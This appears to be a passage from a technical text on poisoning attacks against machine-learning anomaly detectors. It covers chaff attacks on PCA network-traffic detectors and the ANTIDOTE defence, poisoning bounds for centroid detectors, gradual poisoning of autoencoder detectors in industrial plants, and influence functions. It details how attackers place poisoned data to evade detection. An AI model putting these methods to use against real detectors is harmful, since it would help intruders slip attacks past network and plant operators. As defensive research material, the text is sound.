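After the switch, the route lies inside the normal subspace, so ν is zero and a flood along the route leaves no residual. In real traffic the route and the main pattern overlap, so the switch is more gradual. Concentrating the chaff in 1% of the windows requires a tenth of the volume needed when it is spread over half of them, as long as the links can carry the spikes.

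Nelson compared three attackers:

- **Uninformed.** This attacker knows nothing about the traffic and decides at random, window by window, whether to add a fixed amount.
- **Locally informed.** This attacker sees one link and adds (x − α)^θ whenever its traffic x exceeds a level α, usually the average. The exponent θ sets the volume, and θ = 1 doubles every excess over α. Because the chaff arrives when traffic is already high, the covariance term is positive and the same volume buys more variance.
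- **Globally informed.** This attacker sees all links, knows future traffic and can send chaff anywhere. Nobody has such powers, and Nelson included the case as a limit.

For the third attacker, Nelson solved an approximate version of the problem of hiding the largest possible flood. In the solution, all the chaff goes along the target's own route rather than into a large flow that shares a few links with the target. This makes the attack easier to carry out, since a real attacker can send chaff along that route without controlling the rest of the network.

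Accidents can do similar damage. Nelson cites work by Ringberg and colleagues in which routing outages polluted the normal subspace. The Berkeley group also found that keeping more principal components did not protect the detector.

### What ANTIDOTE replaces

ANTIDOTE looks for the direction w that maximizes the rescaled MAD of the projected readings w·y, instead of their standard deviation. An exact formula gives the direction that maximizes the standard deviation, but there is generally no efficient way to find the one that maximizes the MAD, so PCA-Grid has to search for it.

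The search starts from the direction of a single link. It takes the plane through this direction and that of another link, tries evenly spaced angles in the plane, and keeps the direction with the largest MAD. It repeats this with each remaining link, then goes through all the links again with half the range of angles. With eleven angles per plane, for example, the steps are 18° in the first round and 9° in the second. Once the search has found a final direction, it removes that direction from the data and looks for the next.

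ANTIDOTE also replaces the average with the spatial median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the readings. Each reading pulls on this point with the same strength however far away it is, so a minority of readings cannot move it arbitrarily far. The new centre affects the residuals, because the detector measures them from a subspace through the centre. It does not affect which directions the search finds, because the MAD subtracts its own median.

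The last change is to the alarm threshold. Nelson found that the residuals had longer tails than a normal distribution and fitted a Laplace distribution, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides of its centre. The fit uses the median and the MAD of the squared residuals. In a Laplace distribution with centre c and scale b, the MAD is b·ln 2, and a share β of the values lies above c + b·ln(1/(2β)). For a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the threshold is therefore the median plus about 9.0 MADs, compared with 4.6 for a normal distribution. With PCA-Grid, the old Q-statistic threshold was so low that the detector would have flagged far too much normal traffic.

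### What it means for a direction to break

The MAD has a breakdown point of 50%, and by Li and Chen's result, an estimator that maximises the MAD has the same breakdown point.

1. Projecting the readings onto a direction turns each window into one number. If a share ε of the windows is bad, a share ε of the numbers is bad, whichever direction we choose.
2. Suppose all the clean readings lie within a distance R of some point. In any direction, the clean numbers then lie within R of that point's projection.
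3. If fewer than half of the numbers are bad, the median lies in this range too, and more than half of the numbers are within 2R of it. The MAD is at most 2R.
4. This limit is the same for all directions, so the largest MAD that the search can find is also at most 2R, however extreme the bad readings are.

The argument limits the spread along the chosen direction but not where that direction points, which a detector depends on. Since an angle cannot go to infinity, a natural definition is that a direction breaks down when bad data can turn it by 90°. A subspace breaks down when bad data can replace it with one that is at right angles to some direction in the original.

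We can calculate how far the robust direction can turn in the example with standard deviations of 3 and 1. Chaff along the route leaves the main pattern's spread at 3. A direction at angle φ from the main pattern has a clean spread of √(9cos²φ + sin²φ), and the maximum bias calculation for the MAD gives the largest factor by which bad data can inflate that spread. The search can choose the direction only if the inflated spread is at least 3. The table assumes normal traffic and chaff at random times.

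| Share of windows with chaff | Largest inflation of the MAD | Robust direction turns by at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 9° |
| 10% | 1.15 | 31° |
| 30% | 1.84 | 63° |
| 41% | 3.0 | 90° |

These are upper limits, and the actual turn can be much smaller. With chaff in 1% of the windows, PCA's direction can turn by 90°, while ANTIDOTE's moves by less than 10°. The guarantee on ANTIDOTE's direction holds only up to 41% contamination, although the spread stays finite up to 50%. It would hold only up to 30% if the main pattern were just 1.84 times as strong as the route. The closer the two spreads are, the less contamination it takes to swap their order, and the amount needed approaches zero as they become equal.

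This isn't a defect of the MAD, because if two patterns are equally strong in clean data, nothing determines which should come first. But nobody can state a breakdown point for the direction without knowing the clean traffic. For a detector that keeps four directions, the relevant gap in strength is between the fourth and the fifth. Lakhina and colleagues found that three or four directions captured nearly all the variance, which suggests that the fourth was fairly weak and perhaps not much stronger than the fifth.

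### Whether the guarantee reaches the search and the alarm

Li and Chen's result applies to the exact maximum, which PCA-Grid only approximates. The limit on spread still holds, because the search cannot find a MAD larger than the true maximum. The direction is less certain because the search looks at one plane at a time. It may stop at a direction that is the best in every plane it tried but not the best overall, and poison could influence where it stops. Any error in the first direction also affects the later ones, since the search removes each direction from the data before looking for the next. Nelson describes the grid as only a way to approximate the estimator, and attributes the robustness to the estimator itself. The group tried several such approximations and chose PCA-Grid because it resisted their attacks best, which is a sensible reason to choose it but does not prove that the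 approximation is robust.

For a fixed subspace, the threshold has the same 50% breakdown point as the median and the MAD. However, the MAD is multiplied by nine in the threshold, so poison that raises the MAD of the squared residuals by one unit raises the threshold by nine. The subspace isn't fixed either, and if poison turns it, all the residuals change, including those from clean windows. A flood could go undetected because the subspace has turned slightly and the threshold has risen slightly, even though every estimate is still far from breaking down.

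### One week of training, 290,304 attacks

The main experiment used data recorded on the Abilene network between March and September 2004. By then the network had 12 nodes, which gives 144 flows, counting those that enter and leave at the same node. It had 54 links to monitor, including the entry and exit points. Nelson trained the detectors on one week in August and tested them on the next, choosing these two weeks because PCA missed the fewest attacks in them, which favoured the detector under attack.

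To simulate floods, Nelson set one flow in one five-minute window to 120 million bytes, 1.5 times the level that Lakhina and colleagues had treated as anomalous. Repeating this for each of the 144 flows and 2,016 windows in the test week gave 290,304 attacks. Nelson also poisoned one target flow at a time, by adding chaff to it, and averaged the results over all 144 flows.

Without poison, PCA missed 3.67% of the attacks. With 10% chaff, it missed 28% if the attacker was locally informed and 38% if globally informed. The uninformed attacker was less successful than either. Rubinstein, in *Secure Learning and Learning for Security*, summarises the effect of 10% chaff as a sevenfold increase in missed attacks. With about 30% chaff, the globally informed attacker got more than 90% of floods past the detector, though Nelson thought so much extra traffic would probably reveal the poisoning.

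The 10% refers to average traffic on the links along the route. An Abilene flow crosses 4.5 links on average, so each link carries about 144 × 4.5/54 = 12 flows. If all flows were the same size, raising the link totals by 10% would take chaff equal to 1.2 times the target flow, which would more than double that flow. An operator who could measure flows directly might well notice the increase.

ANTIDOTE missed roughly half as many attacks as PCA at any given level of chaff. Against the locally informed attacker with 10% chaff, that implies a miss rate of about 14%, still nearly four times PCA's rate on clean data.

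The rate of missed attacks alone could mislead, because a detector can catch more attacks by raising more alarms. Nelson therefore varied each detector's threshold over its full range and measured the area under the curve of detections against false alarms. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen attack leaves a larger residual than a randomly chosen normal window. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing.

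PCA did very slightly better than ANTIDOTE on clean data. With 5% chaff, ANTIDOTE was ahead, and at 10% it did better on most of the 144 flows, usually by a wide margin. PCA's lead on the others was negligible, since both detectors were nearly perfect there. Above 20% chaff, PCA was close to random guessing, while ANTIDOTE stayed fairly stable. PCA therefore broke down at around 20% chaff by the standard Xuming He proposed for classifiers, which defines breakdown as doing no better than a random guess.

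The area under the ROC curve doesn't depend on the threshold, so ANTIDOTE's advantage on this measure must come from its directions and centre, not from the Laplace fit. It is harder to tell what halved the missed attacks, because ANTIDOTE also changed the threshold.

PCA was also poor at detecting attacks on some flows even without poisoning. The two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles had low residual rates in week after week of clean data, so an attacker who happened to choose one of them would not have needed chaff. PCA-Grid gave high residual rates for every flow except the one that enters and leaves at Washington, which was moderately exposed under both methods.

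### Raising the dose week by week

A sudden 10% rise in traffic is conspicuous. Nelson also tested a slower attack, called Boiling Frog, in which the attacker starts with a little chaff and sends more each week. The detector retrains weekly on the previous week's traffic, after discarding the windows it flagged.

The real data were unsuitable for this test because PCA often performed poorly over the six months of Abilene data even without an attack. Lakhina and colleagues had cited evidence that the subspace was reasonably stable from week to week. Nelson therefore simulated traffic that did not drift. Each simulated flow combined cycles of between 1.5 hours and seven days, fitted to the real flow, with random noise and occasional harmless spikes. Such traffic is the easiest kind for PCA to learn, so an attack that succeeds on it is likely to be a threat elsewhere too. The results are less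 informative about ANTIDOTE because the simulation did not test whether it could distinguish a slow attack from harmless drift.

| Weekly growth in traffic on the attacked links | PCA | ANTIDOTE |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Misses rise slowly over many weeks | Under 20% missed after ten weeks |
| 2% | Over 50% missed after ten weeks | Under 20% missed after ten weeks |
| 5% | 50% missed after three weeks | Misses peak after a few weeks, then fall |
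| 15% | Over 70% missed after three weeks | Misses peak after a few weeks, then fall |

An attacker who poisoned a single week of traffic needed about 18% chaff to make PCA miss half of the attacks. Nelson contrasts this with the 5% schedule, which did the same in three weeks. But if the weekly rises compound, traffic reaches 1.05³ = 1.16 times its original level after three weeks on that schedule, and 1.22 times after ten weeks on the 2% schedule. If so, the slow attack eventually needs about as much chaff as the fast one, and its main advantage is that traffic changes little from week to week.

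Discarding flagged windows did little to protect PCA. On the three slower schedules, PCA rejected only about 5% of the chaff each week. On the 15% schedule it rejected much more at first, but after a month its model was so distorted that the rate fell to the same level. ANTIDOTE started at about 9% and, on the two fast schedules, was rejecting most of the chaff within a few weeks. Its model of normal traffic changed more slowly than the attack, so the growing chaff stood out more each week. A patient attacker would choose the 1% or 2% schedule, where ANTIDOTE's rejection rate hardly rose and its misses kept rising slowly, though they seemed to level off eventually.

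### Why chaff in half the windows worked best against the MAD

Globally informed chaff was the most effective attack against PCA but the least effective against ANTIDOTE. The uninformed attack, which did the least damage to PCA, was among the most effective against ANTIDOTE.

The share of affected windows explains much of this. In Nelson's approximation, the globally informed attacker maximises a sum of squares, one for each window. Adding an amount a of chaff to a window with traffic x raises its square by 2ax + a², so the attacker gains more by adding chaff to windows that are already busy. Some of the resulting points lay too far from the rest to fit on Nelson's plot. The MAD resists extreme points when they occur in only a small share of windows.

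Random chaff adds the same amount to about half of the windows, which puts it at the MAD's breakdown point whatever its volume. In the example with spreads of 3 and 1, suppose that half of the windows on the route receive an extra amount a. The median lies midway between the two groups, about a/2 from each, so the rescaled MAD is about a/(2 × 0.6745). It exceeds 3 once a is above 4.05. PCA switches to the route only when a reaches 5.7, so the robust measure is easier to fool than PCA with this particular chaff.

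Nelson gives a similar explanation, that no subspace method can easily tell the original half of the data from the shifted half. But the measured effect was small compared with what the informed attackers did to PCA. One possible reason is that at 10% chaff, each affected window carries about a fifth more traffic than average, which may be less than the links' ordinary daily variation.

Locally informed chaff also reaches a large share of windows, close to half if traffic is above its average about half of the time. Both realistic attacks therefore contaminated at or near 50% of windows even when they added very little traffic, so the breakdown point's guarantee was of little or no help in predicting the results. ANTIDOTE still held up fairly well because the attacks added only a modest amount to most windows. An attacker could also reach 50% contamination by volume by adding an enormous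 amount of traffic to a single window, which the MAD would ignore. Predicting the damage requires knowing both the share of windows contaminated and the amount added to each.

### The unknown worst case

Nelson listed the worst-case attack on ANTIDOTE as an open question, acknowledging that another poisoning scheme might do much more damage. Nelson thought it unlikely that any attack could ruin the detector completely, because it uses robust estimators. That seems too optimistic as a general claim, because the 50% guarantee covers only attackers who control a minority of windows, and an attacker can add chaff to every window. The globally informed attack doesn't show the worst case for ANTIDOTE, because Nelson designed it to defeat PCA, and an attacker who knew about the MAD would send different chaff.

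*Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019), a textbook chapter on the same detector, again describes the robust version as resilient to poisoning. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Subspace Learning* (Li, Lai and Cui, 2020) came closer to a worst-case analysis. Li, Lai and Cui observed that earlier work on robust subspaces assumed either a few gross outliers or small noise everywhere. They considered an adversary who sees the whole data matrix and may then change all of it. They worked out which change turns the learned subspace furthest, first for changes with a single pattern across links and windows, and then without that restriction.

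An adversary who can alter every reading can do more than one who sends chaff. In the example, this adversary could weaken the main pattern from 3 to 2 and strengthen the route from 1 to 2, and any further such change would make PCA switch. The root-mean-square change is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 units per window, whereas random chaff needs at least 2.8 because it cannot reduce anyone's traffic. These results concern subspaces that maximise variance, so they do not answer Nelson's question about ANTIDOTE.

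## Detectors that retrain on what they accept: poisoning limits for centroid models

Nobody knows the worst attack on ANTIDOTE, partly because its search and its alarm are hard to analyse together. The centroid detector, which accepts any item within a radius r of its average c, is simple enough that we can calculate exact limits on poisoning. An average has a breakdown point of zero, but if the operator retrains only on accepted items, a poisoned item must lie within r of c to have any effect. Each one then moves the centre only slightly, so the attacker must shift it towards the attack in many small steps.

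Nelson and Anthony Joseph analysed this attack in 2006. The textbook chapter *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* (a hypersphere is a ball in any number of dimensions), by Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019), traces the problem to work on virus and intrusion detectors. Kloft and Laskov extended the analysis to detectors that discard old data and to attackers whose poisoned data arrives mixed with normal traffic.

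### Where to put each poisoned item

Let c₀ be the original centre and a the direction from c₀ to the attack, as a vector of length one. Kloft and Laskov measure the attacker's progress by the displacement

D = (c − c₀)·a / r

which is how far the centre has moved towards the attack, in radii. An attack at distance d from the original centre gets through once D reaches d/r − 1. On the web form, the centre is 50, the radius is 10 and the attack has 65 characters, so the attacker needs D = 0.5.

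When a detector adds an item x to its average, the centre c moves by a small fraction of x − c. The attacker's best x is therefore the accepted point furthest in the attack direction a, which is c + ra, on the edge of the ball. On the web form, the attacker starts with a 60-character request. This moves the ball slightly, so the next request can be slightly longer.

The radius stays fixed throughout. Kloft and Laskov consider this realistic because operators usually set the threshold by hand, and they point out that learning the radius would give the attacker a second target.

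### A detector that keeps all its data

Suppose the detector has n clean items, never discards anything, and receives nothing but poison.

1. After the k-th poisoned item, the average covers n + k items, so that item has moved the centre by 1/(n + k) radii.
2. After i poisoned items, D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i).
3. Each term 1/(n + k) is smaller than the area under the curve 1/x between n + k − 1 and n + k. The whole sum is therefore smaller than the area between n and n + i, which is ln(n + i) − ln(n).

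This gives Nelson and Joseph's result,

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

or, solved for the number of items, i ≥ n(e^D − 1). With 1,000 clean items, moving the centre by one radius takes about 1,718 poisoned ones, and moving it by three takes about 19,000. At D = 1, poison makes up 63% of the data, more than it takes to break a median. Screening the training data has turned one of the least robust estimators into one that is quite hard to move.

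The drawback is that the detector adapts just as slowly to legitimate changes in traffic. Once it has averaged a million items, the next thousand barely move its centroid, whoever sent them, which defeats the purpose of retraining.

### A detector that forgets

A detector can keep adapting if it always averages over the same number of items, n, and removes one whenever it adds one. In the simplest version, it removes a copy of the current average, so the update is

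c′ = c + (x − c)/n

A poisoned item at the edge of the ball now always moves the centre by 1/n radii, because n no longer grows. After i poisoned items,

D = i/n

With n = 1,000, an attacker needs 1,000 items to move the centroid one radius and 3,000 to move it three. Removing a random item gives the same result on average. Kloft and Laskov concluded that such a detector is not secure against an attacker who supplies all of its training data.

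They treat a detector that removes its oldest item as nearly the same case, but it seems weaker. While clean items are leaving the window, each new poisoned item lies D + 1 radii ahead of the original centre, and the item it replaces lies on average at the original centre. Each step is therefore (D + 1)/n radii instead of 1/n, and after i poisoned items D is about e^(i/n) − 1. With n = 1,000, the attacker needs only about 693 items to move the centre by one radius. This matters because training on the most recent traffic is a natural way to run a detector.

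A detector can also make room for each new item by removing the old item most similar to it. Poisoned items should then tend to replace each other, while the clean items stay. Kloft and Laskov simulated an attack on this rule and found that the centre still moved at a steady rate. For each training item, the attack took the region closer to that item than to any other and found the point there that would move the centre furthest. It then sent whichever of these points would move the centre most. They ran 500 such steps against 100 normally distributed items in between 2 and 100 dimensions. The centre moved slowly in two dimensions, but in high dimensions it moved faster than under the simplest rule.

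The reason is that in high dimensions even an item's nearest neighbour is far away, so replacing it moves the centre a long way. If n equal regions, one per item, fill a ball of radius r in d dimensions, each has a radius of roughly r/n^(1/d). For 100 items, this is a tenth of r in two dimensions and 95% of r in 100 dimensions.

### When normal traffic pulls the centre back

These results assume that the attacker sends everything the detector trains on, but in practice normal traffic keeps arriving. Let ν now stand for the attacker's share of the incoming items, and suppose for the moment that the detector accepts every normal item.

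1. With probability ν, the next item is poisoned and moves the centre forward by 1/n radii.
2. With probability 1 − ν, it is normal. Normal items lie on average at the original centre, D radii behind, so a normal item pulls the centre back by D/n radii on average.
3. The two effects balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, or D = ν/(1 − ν).

The expected displacement rises towards this value and never exceeds it:

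E(D) ≤ ν/(1 − ν)

The limit doesn't depend on n or on how long the attack lasts. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the centre by 0.053 radii on average, even after years. In Kloft and Laskov's simulation of this case, which used a window of 100,000 items, the centre followed the predicted curve closely over 500,000 arrivals.

An attacker must control more than half of all traffic to move the centre by one radius. At exactly half, the centre approaches that distance but never reaches it. With 60% of the traffic and a window of 1,000, the attacker moves the centre this far after about 2,750 arrivals, of which about 1,650 are poisoned. Without any normal traffic, it would take 1,000 poisoned arrivals.

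### The critical traffic share

Solving the last bound for ν gives the smallest share of traffic with which a particular attack can succeed:

ν ≥ D/(1 + D)

Since D = d/r − 1, this critical traffic share is 1 − r/d. An attack two radii from the centre needs half the traffic, and one just outside the ball needs almost none. The table compares the limits for n = 1,000. Its two middle columns assume that the attacker sends all the traffic, and the fixed window uses the simplest removal rule.

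| Distance of the attack from the centre | Displacement needed | Poisoned items if all data are kept | Poisoned items with a fixed window | Critical traffic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 radii | 0.5 | 649 | 500 | 33% |
| 2 radii | 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 3 radii | 2 | 6,389 | 2,000 | 67% |
| 4 radii | 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 | 75% |

Like a breakdown point, the critical share is the fraction of bad data at which the detector fails. But failure here means accepting one chosen attack, as it does in the target-specific tolerances for a single round of training, so the critical share depends on the attacker's target.

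As the target moves further away, the critical share approaches 100%. Taken literally, this means that an attacker with 99% of the traffic could not push the centre arbitrarily far, although no translation equivariant estimate can withstand poisoning of much more than half its data. The detector appears to exceed that limit because the calculation assumes information that an ordinary estimator lacks: the detector starts from a centre known to be clean and accepts every normal item however far the centre has moved. A real detector could not accept every normal item in this way, because it cannot know which distant items are normal.

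### What happens when the detector rejects normal items

Suppose normal requests on the web form range evenly from 40 to 60 characters, and an attacker has moved the centre to 55. The detector now accepts 45 to 65 characters, so it rejects the shortest quarter of normal requests, which would have pulled the centre back the most. The remaining three quarters average 52.5 characters, 2.5 below the centre. If rejected requests count as zero, normal requests pull the centre back with an average strength of 0.75 × 2.5, or about 1.9, instead of 5. A poisoned request pulls it forward with a strength of 10. The attacker can therefore hold the centre at 55 with about 16% of the traffic, less than half of the 33% in the table.

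The pull of normal traffic is strongest when the centre reaches 60, where the detector rejects half of the normal requests. The accepted half pulls the centre back, and the average pull across all normal requests is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. An attacker with 20% of the traffic can just match this. With a larger share, the attacker moves the centre past 60, the pull weakens, and the centre keeps moving. The breakdown point for this detector and this traffic is therefore 20%.

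A shop that rejected a quarter of its customers' requests would presumably notice before then. Kloft and Laskov build this into a second version of their model, in which the detector returns to a safe earlier state whenever its false alarm rate exceeds a limit α. They prove that

E(D) ≤ (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

The denominator includes the factor 1 − α because fewer normal items pull the centre back. The added term α(1 − ν) covers the case where the rejected items are the ones that would have pulled hardest. With α = 0.5% and ν = 5%, the limit rises only from 0.053 to 0.058 radii. A tight cap on false alarms therefore nearly restores the earlier result without requiring the detector to recognise normal items.

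The proof also assumes that the original training data is clean and that normal traffic varies symmetrically around the original centre along the direction of the attack. That centre must stay fixed, which conflicts with the usual reason for retraining, to follow drift in normal traffic. If normal traffic drifts towards the attack, the drift supplies part of the displacement the attacker needs. Finally, poisoned and normal items must arrive in random order, with each item having the same probability ν of being poisoned.

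Kloft and Laskov warn that setting the cap too low would keep retraining switched off almost permanently. An attacker who wanted the detector to become outdated could try to trigger the cap on purpose.

### Tests on real web requests

Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on ten days of web traffic from a Fraunhofer research institute. They drew a random sample of 2,950 normal requests from a total of 145,069. Their attacks were 69 instances from 20 classes of exploit, which are inputs that make a vulnerable program run an attacker's code. They took the exploits from Metasploit, a toolkit for security testing, and edited them to resemble the normal requests except in the malicious part.

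The detector represented each request as a vector of how often each possible three-byte sequence appeared, scaled to length one. With 256 possible bytes, the vectors had almost 17 million dimensions, though about 250 directions captured 99% of the variation. Without poisoning, the detector separated attacks from normal requests very well.

In the first test, the attacker controlled all new training data. The detector trained on 250 requests, and each new request replaced the one most similar to it. Attacks from all 20 classes got through after the attacker replaced between 2% and 35% of the training requests, or roughly 5 to 88 of them.

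An ideal poisoned point may not correspond to any real request, and finding the closest real one is computationally intractable in general. The attacker can approximate the ideal point by joining copies of recorded normal requests in suitable proportions. The attacker can then put the result in the body of a type of request that needs no body, where the server ignores it. Such requests can become conspicuously long. The approximations also slowed the attack to about half the rate i/n.

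To study attackers who control only part of the traffic, Kloft and Laskov measured how far each exploit lay outside the ball around 1,000 normal requests, with the radius set for a false alarm rate of 0.1%. They then calculated the critical shares. The table gives five of the 20 classes, including the lowest and highest.

| Exploit | Distance beyond the boundary, in radii | Critical traffic share |
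|---|---|---|
| ALT-N WebAdmin overflow | 0.058 | 5.5% |
| AWStats ConfigDir execution | 0.067 | 6.3% |
| PHP include | 0.097 | 8.8% |
| HTTP tunnel | 0.160 | 13.8% |
| IIS 5.0 WebDAV | 0.179 | 15.2% |

Fifteen of the 20 classes had critical shares between 13% and 15.2%, and no class had a higher one. The way the detector represents requests may explain this limit. Each request is a vector of length one with no negative entries, so it can be at most √(1 + ‖c‖²) from the centre. A different representation could put more distance between normal requests and attacks, which would raise the critical shares without any change to the estimator.

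Simulated attacks agreed well with the predictions. The WebDAV exploit got through when the attacker had 16% of the traffic but not 14%, and the WebAdmin exploit got through at 6% but not 4.5%. The limit applies to the centre's average position, so the boundary is slightly blurred. For a window of 1,000 and an attacker with 14% of the traffic, a rough calculation gives the centre's position a standard deviation of about 0.01 radii. An attacker slightly below the critical share might therefore succeed by waiting for a favourable fluctuation.

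Kloft and Laskov suggest that supplying 5–20% of the traffic could be impractical for an attacker on a busy site. That seems right if the attacker has to maintain this share all the time, but a burst could take far fewer requests. The institute's server received about ten requests a minute on average. If an attacker sent 180 poisoned requests within one minute, only about ten normal ones would arrive alongside them, and D would reach roughly 180/1,000 = 0.18. That value is enough for the WebDAV exploit, yet the 180 requests are only 1.2% of a day's traffic. Training on a random sample of each day's requests would remove this advantage, because the burst would make up only about 1.2% of the sample.

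Kloft and Laskov found that a false alarm limit of 0.5% was high enough not to disrupt normal operation in their tests. They measured the rate on 500 held-out normal requests, so the limit fell between two and three false alarms. An operator would want a much larger sample before using this limit to switch off retraining. Kloft and Laskov recommend storing new data for a period, such as 24 hours, until the estimate is reliable.

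### Gradual poisoning of neural detectors

Later detectors often replaced the centre with a neural network, such as an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on normal data reconstructs unusual inputs less accurately than normal ones, so a detector can flag inputs with large reconstruction errors. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) tested whether an attacker could poison such a detector gradually. Its title refers to Boiling Frog, the multi-week attack on the PCA detector.

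The setting is an industrial plant, where an attacker who controls a water-level sensor might report that a full tank is nearly empty, so that the pumps keep running and the tank overflows. The detector receives the same false reading and should flag it. Like the centroid detector, it retrains only on data that raised no alarm.

One of their two algorithms closely resembles dragging a ball. It generates false readings halfway between the current poison and the planned attack. If these would raise an alarm, it tries a shorter step. Otherwise it adds them to the training data, retrains the detector and continues from there. The other algorithm works backwards through the network's training to calculate which change to the poison would help the attack most.

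On artificial wave signals, the amount of poison needed grew almost in proportion to the size of the training set, as it does for a centroid. Larger attacks needed more poison than there was original training data, and beyond a certain size both algorithms failed. Kravchik and Shabtai also tried ten attacks recorded at a small water treatment plant built for security research in Singapore. They could not hide any at full strength. Weakened versions of four attacks got through, one without any poison because the alarm threshold was too high. Halving the threshold stopped that one, and adding two related sensors to the model stopped the other three. They concluded that such detectors are hard to manipulate.

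Later that year, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai largely reversed this conclusion in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020). They simulated seven attacks on the same plant. The stepwise algorithm hid six of them at every setting in the main comparison and the seventh at one setting. In several cases, it needed only a single stretch of false readings. In their tests on artificial signals, an attacker with unlimited time could get almost any attack accepted.

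The choice of attacks probably explains part of the difference. In the earlier study, some false readings lay far outside the training data, in one case by more than 20 times the normal range. The later study left out the most extreme attacks, and its false readings differed from the true ones by no more than the full normal range. Kloft and Laskov had argued that experiments cannot establish security, because security depends on what could happen rather than on what happens on average. The earlier study had shown only that two algorithms failed against ten attacks, and nobody had proved a limit like ν/(1 − ν) for an autoencoder.

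Lowering the alarm threshold was an effective defence in both studies, and the centroid model helps to explain why. Reducing the radius on the web form from 10 to 5 raises the displacement needed for the 65-character attack from 0.5 to 2 radii, so with a fixed window of 100 requests the attacker needs 200 poisoned requests instead of 50. A lower threshold usually causes more false alarms, but Kravchik and colleagues could reduce the threshold for the water plant from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing any. Making the network reconstruct longer stretches of readings at once also helped. One attack needed a single poisoned stretch when the network reconstructed two readings at a time, and 15 when it reconstructed 30.

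These tests used recorded data, which cannot respond to an attacker. In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) added a simulated chemical plant whose controller reacts to false readings as they arrive. When the controller opens a valve or starts a pump in response to the poison, other readings change, which can expose the poison or weaken the attack.

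## Influence functions for trained classifiers

Hampel's influence function applies to almost any model trained by minimising a loss, not only to estimates of centre and spread. It estimates how far one training item moved the model, without retraining. Defenders have used this estimate to look for poisoned items, and attackers have used it to design them.

### How one item moves a fitted model

Let θ be the model's parameters and ℓ(z, θ) its loss on item z, which is high when the model does badly on z. Training finds the parameters θ̂ with the smallest total loss. Suppose someone then adds an item z with weight w, where an ordinary item has weight 1.

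1. Before the addition, the slopes of all the items' losses cancel at θ̂, because θ̂ is a minimum.
2. The new item adds a slope of w∇ℓ(z, θ̂), where the gradient ∇ℓ lists the slope with respect to each parameter.
3. If the parameters move by a small amount Δ, the total slope of the old items changes from zero to about HΔ. Here H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, which measures its curvature.
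4. The new minimum is where the two cancel, so HΔ + w∇ℓ(z, θ̂) = 0, which gives

Δ ≈ −w·H⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ̂)

The influence of z is therefore −H⁻¹∇ℓ, and removing an item (w = −1) reverses the sign. The pulls balance as they do for M-estimators, with −∇ℓ as the pull. For the mean of the ten traffic readings, H is 10, and the formula predicts that adding a reading of 10,000 raises the mean by 9,950/10 = 995, compared with an actual rise of 904.5.

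An operator usually cares more about predictions than parameters. Multiplying the parameter change Δ by the gradient of a test item's loss estimates the change in that loss. Koh and Liang brought this calculation into modern machine learning in 2017, and researchers soon used it to find outliers in training data and to craft poisoned examples.

### A ridge regression checked by hand

Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. Suppose a detector predicts the traffic y on one link as θx, where x is the traffic on another, by minimising

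½Σ(yᵢ − θxᵢ)² + ½λθ²

The training items (x, y) are (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 6) and (4, 8), and λ is 10. Then Σx² = 30 and Σxy = 60, so H = 30 + 10 = 40 and θ̂ = 60/40 = 1.5. For a new item (x, y), the formula predicts that θ̂ changes by x(y − θ̂x)/H, while retraining with the item changes it by x(y − θ̂x)/(H + x²).

| Change to the training set | Predicted change in θ | Actual change in θ |
|---|---|---|
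| Add (2, 1) | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| Add (10, 0) | −3.75 | −1.07 |
| Remove (10, 0) again | +0.31 | +1.07 |

The formula works well for the first item but badly for the second, (10, 0), because it treats the curvature as fixed. That item contributes 100 to the curvature, more than all the other items and the penalty together. The predicted effect is 3.5 times too large for adding the item and 3.5 times too small for removing it, and a defender looking for poison needs the prediction for removal.

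When a single item is removed, the actual change is the predicted change divided by 1 − h, where h is the item's share of the curvature (here 100/140, or 71%).

### Classifiers with bounded influence

In the ridge example, an attacker can also raise y, and the pull grows in proportion. A classifier's labels can only be −1 or 1, so the attacker can use extreme values of x but not of y.

Many classifiers of the 2000s used a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two items are. The classifier gives each item an output f(x), built from its similarity to the training items, and the sign of the output decides the class. The best known is the support vector machine (SVM). Its hinge loss is zero for outputs of at least 1 on the correct side and rises in a straight line below that. Training minimises

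average loss + λ‖f‖²

where ‖f‖ measures the size of the function and λ sets the strength of the penalty, or regularisation.

Christmann and Steinwart (2004), in *On Robustness Properties of Convex Risk Minimization Methods for Pattern Recognition*, gave conditions under which such classifiers have bounded influence functions, treating SVMs and kernel logistic regression as special cases. Their later paper on regression, *Consistency and robustness of kernel-based regression in convex risk minimization* (2007), has close analogues of most of these results, with three conditions:

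- The kernel is bounded. The Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²) never exceeds 1, while the linear kernel x·x′ has no upper limit.
- The loss is convex and its slope has a maximum. This is true of the hinge and logistic losses but not of squared loss.
- λ is above zero.

If a share ε of the data is poisoned, f then changes by at most

2εκL/λ

where L is the steepest slope of the loss and κ² is the largest value of k(x, x). An individual output changes by at most κ times this. The first two conditions cap the pull of each item. The penalty adds curvature in every direction, so a capped pull can move f only a limited distance. Halving λ halves this guaranteed curvature and doubles the bound.

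For a Gaussian kernel and the hinge loss, κ and L are both 1. If 1% of the training data is poisoned, outputs can change by at most 0.02 when λ is 1 and by at most 0.2 when λ is 0.1. When λ is 0.01, the bound is 2, which no longer rules out reversing predictions with outputs of 1 or −1.

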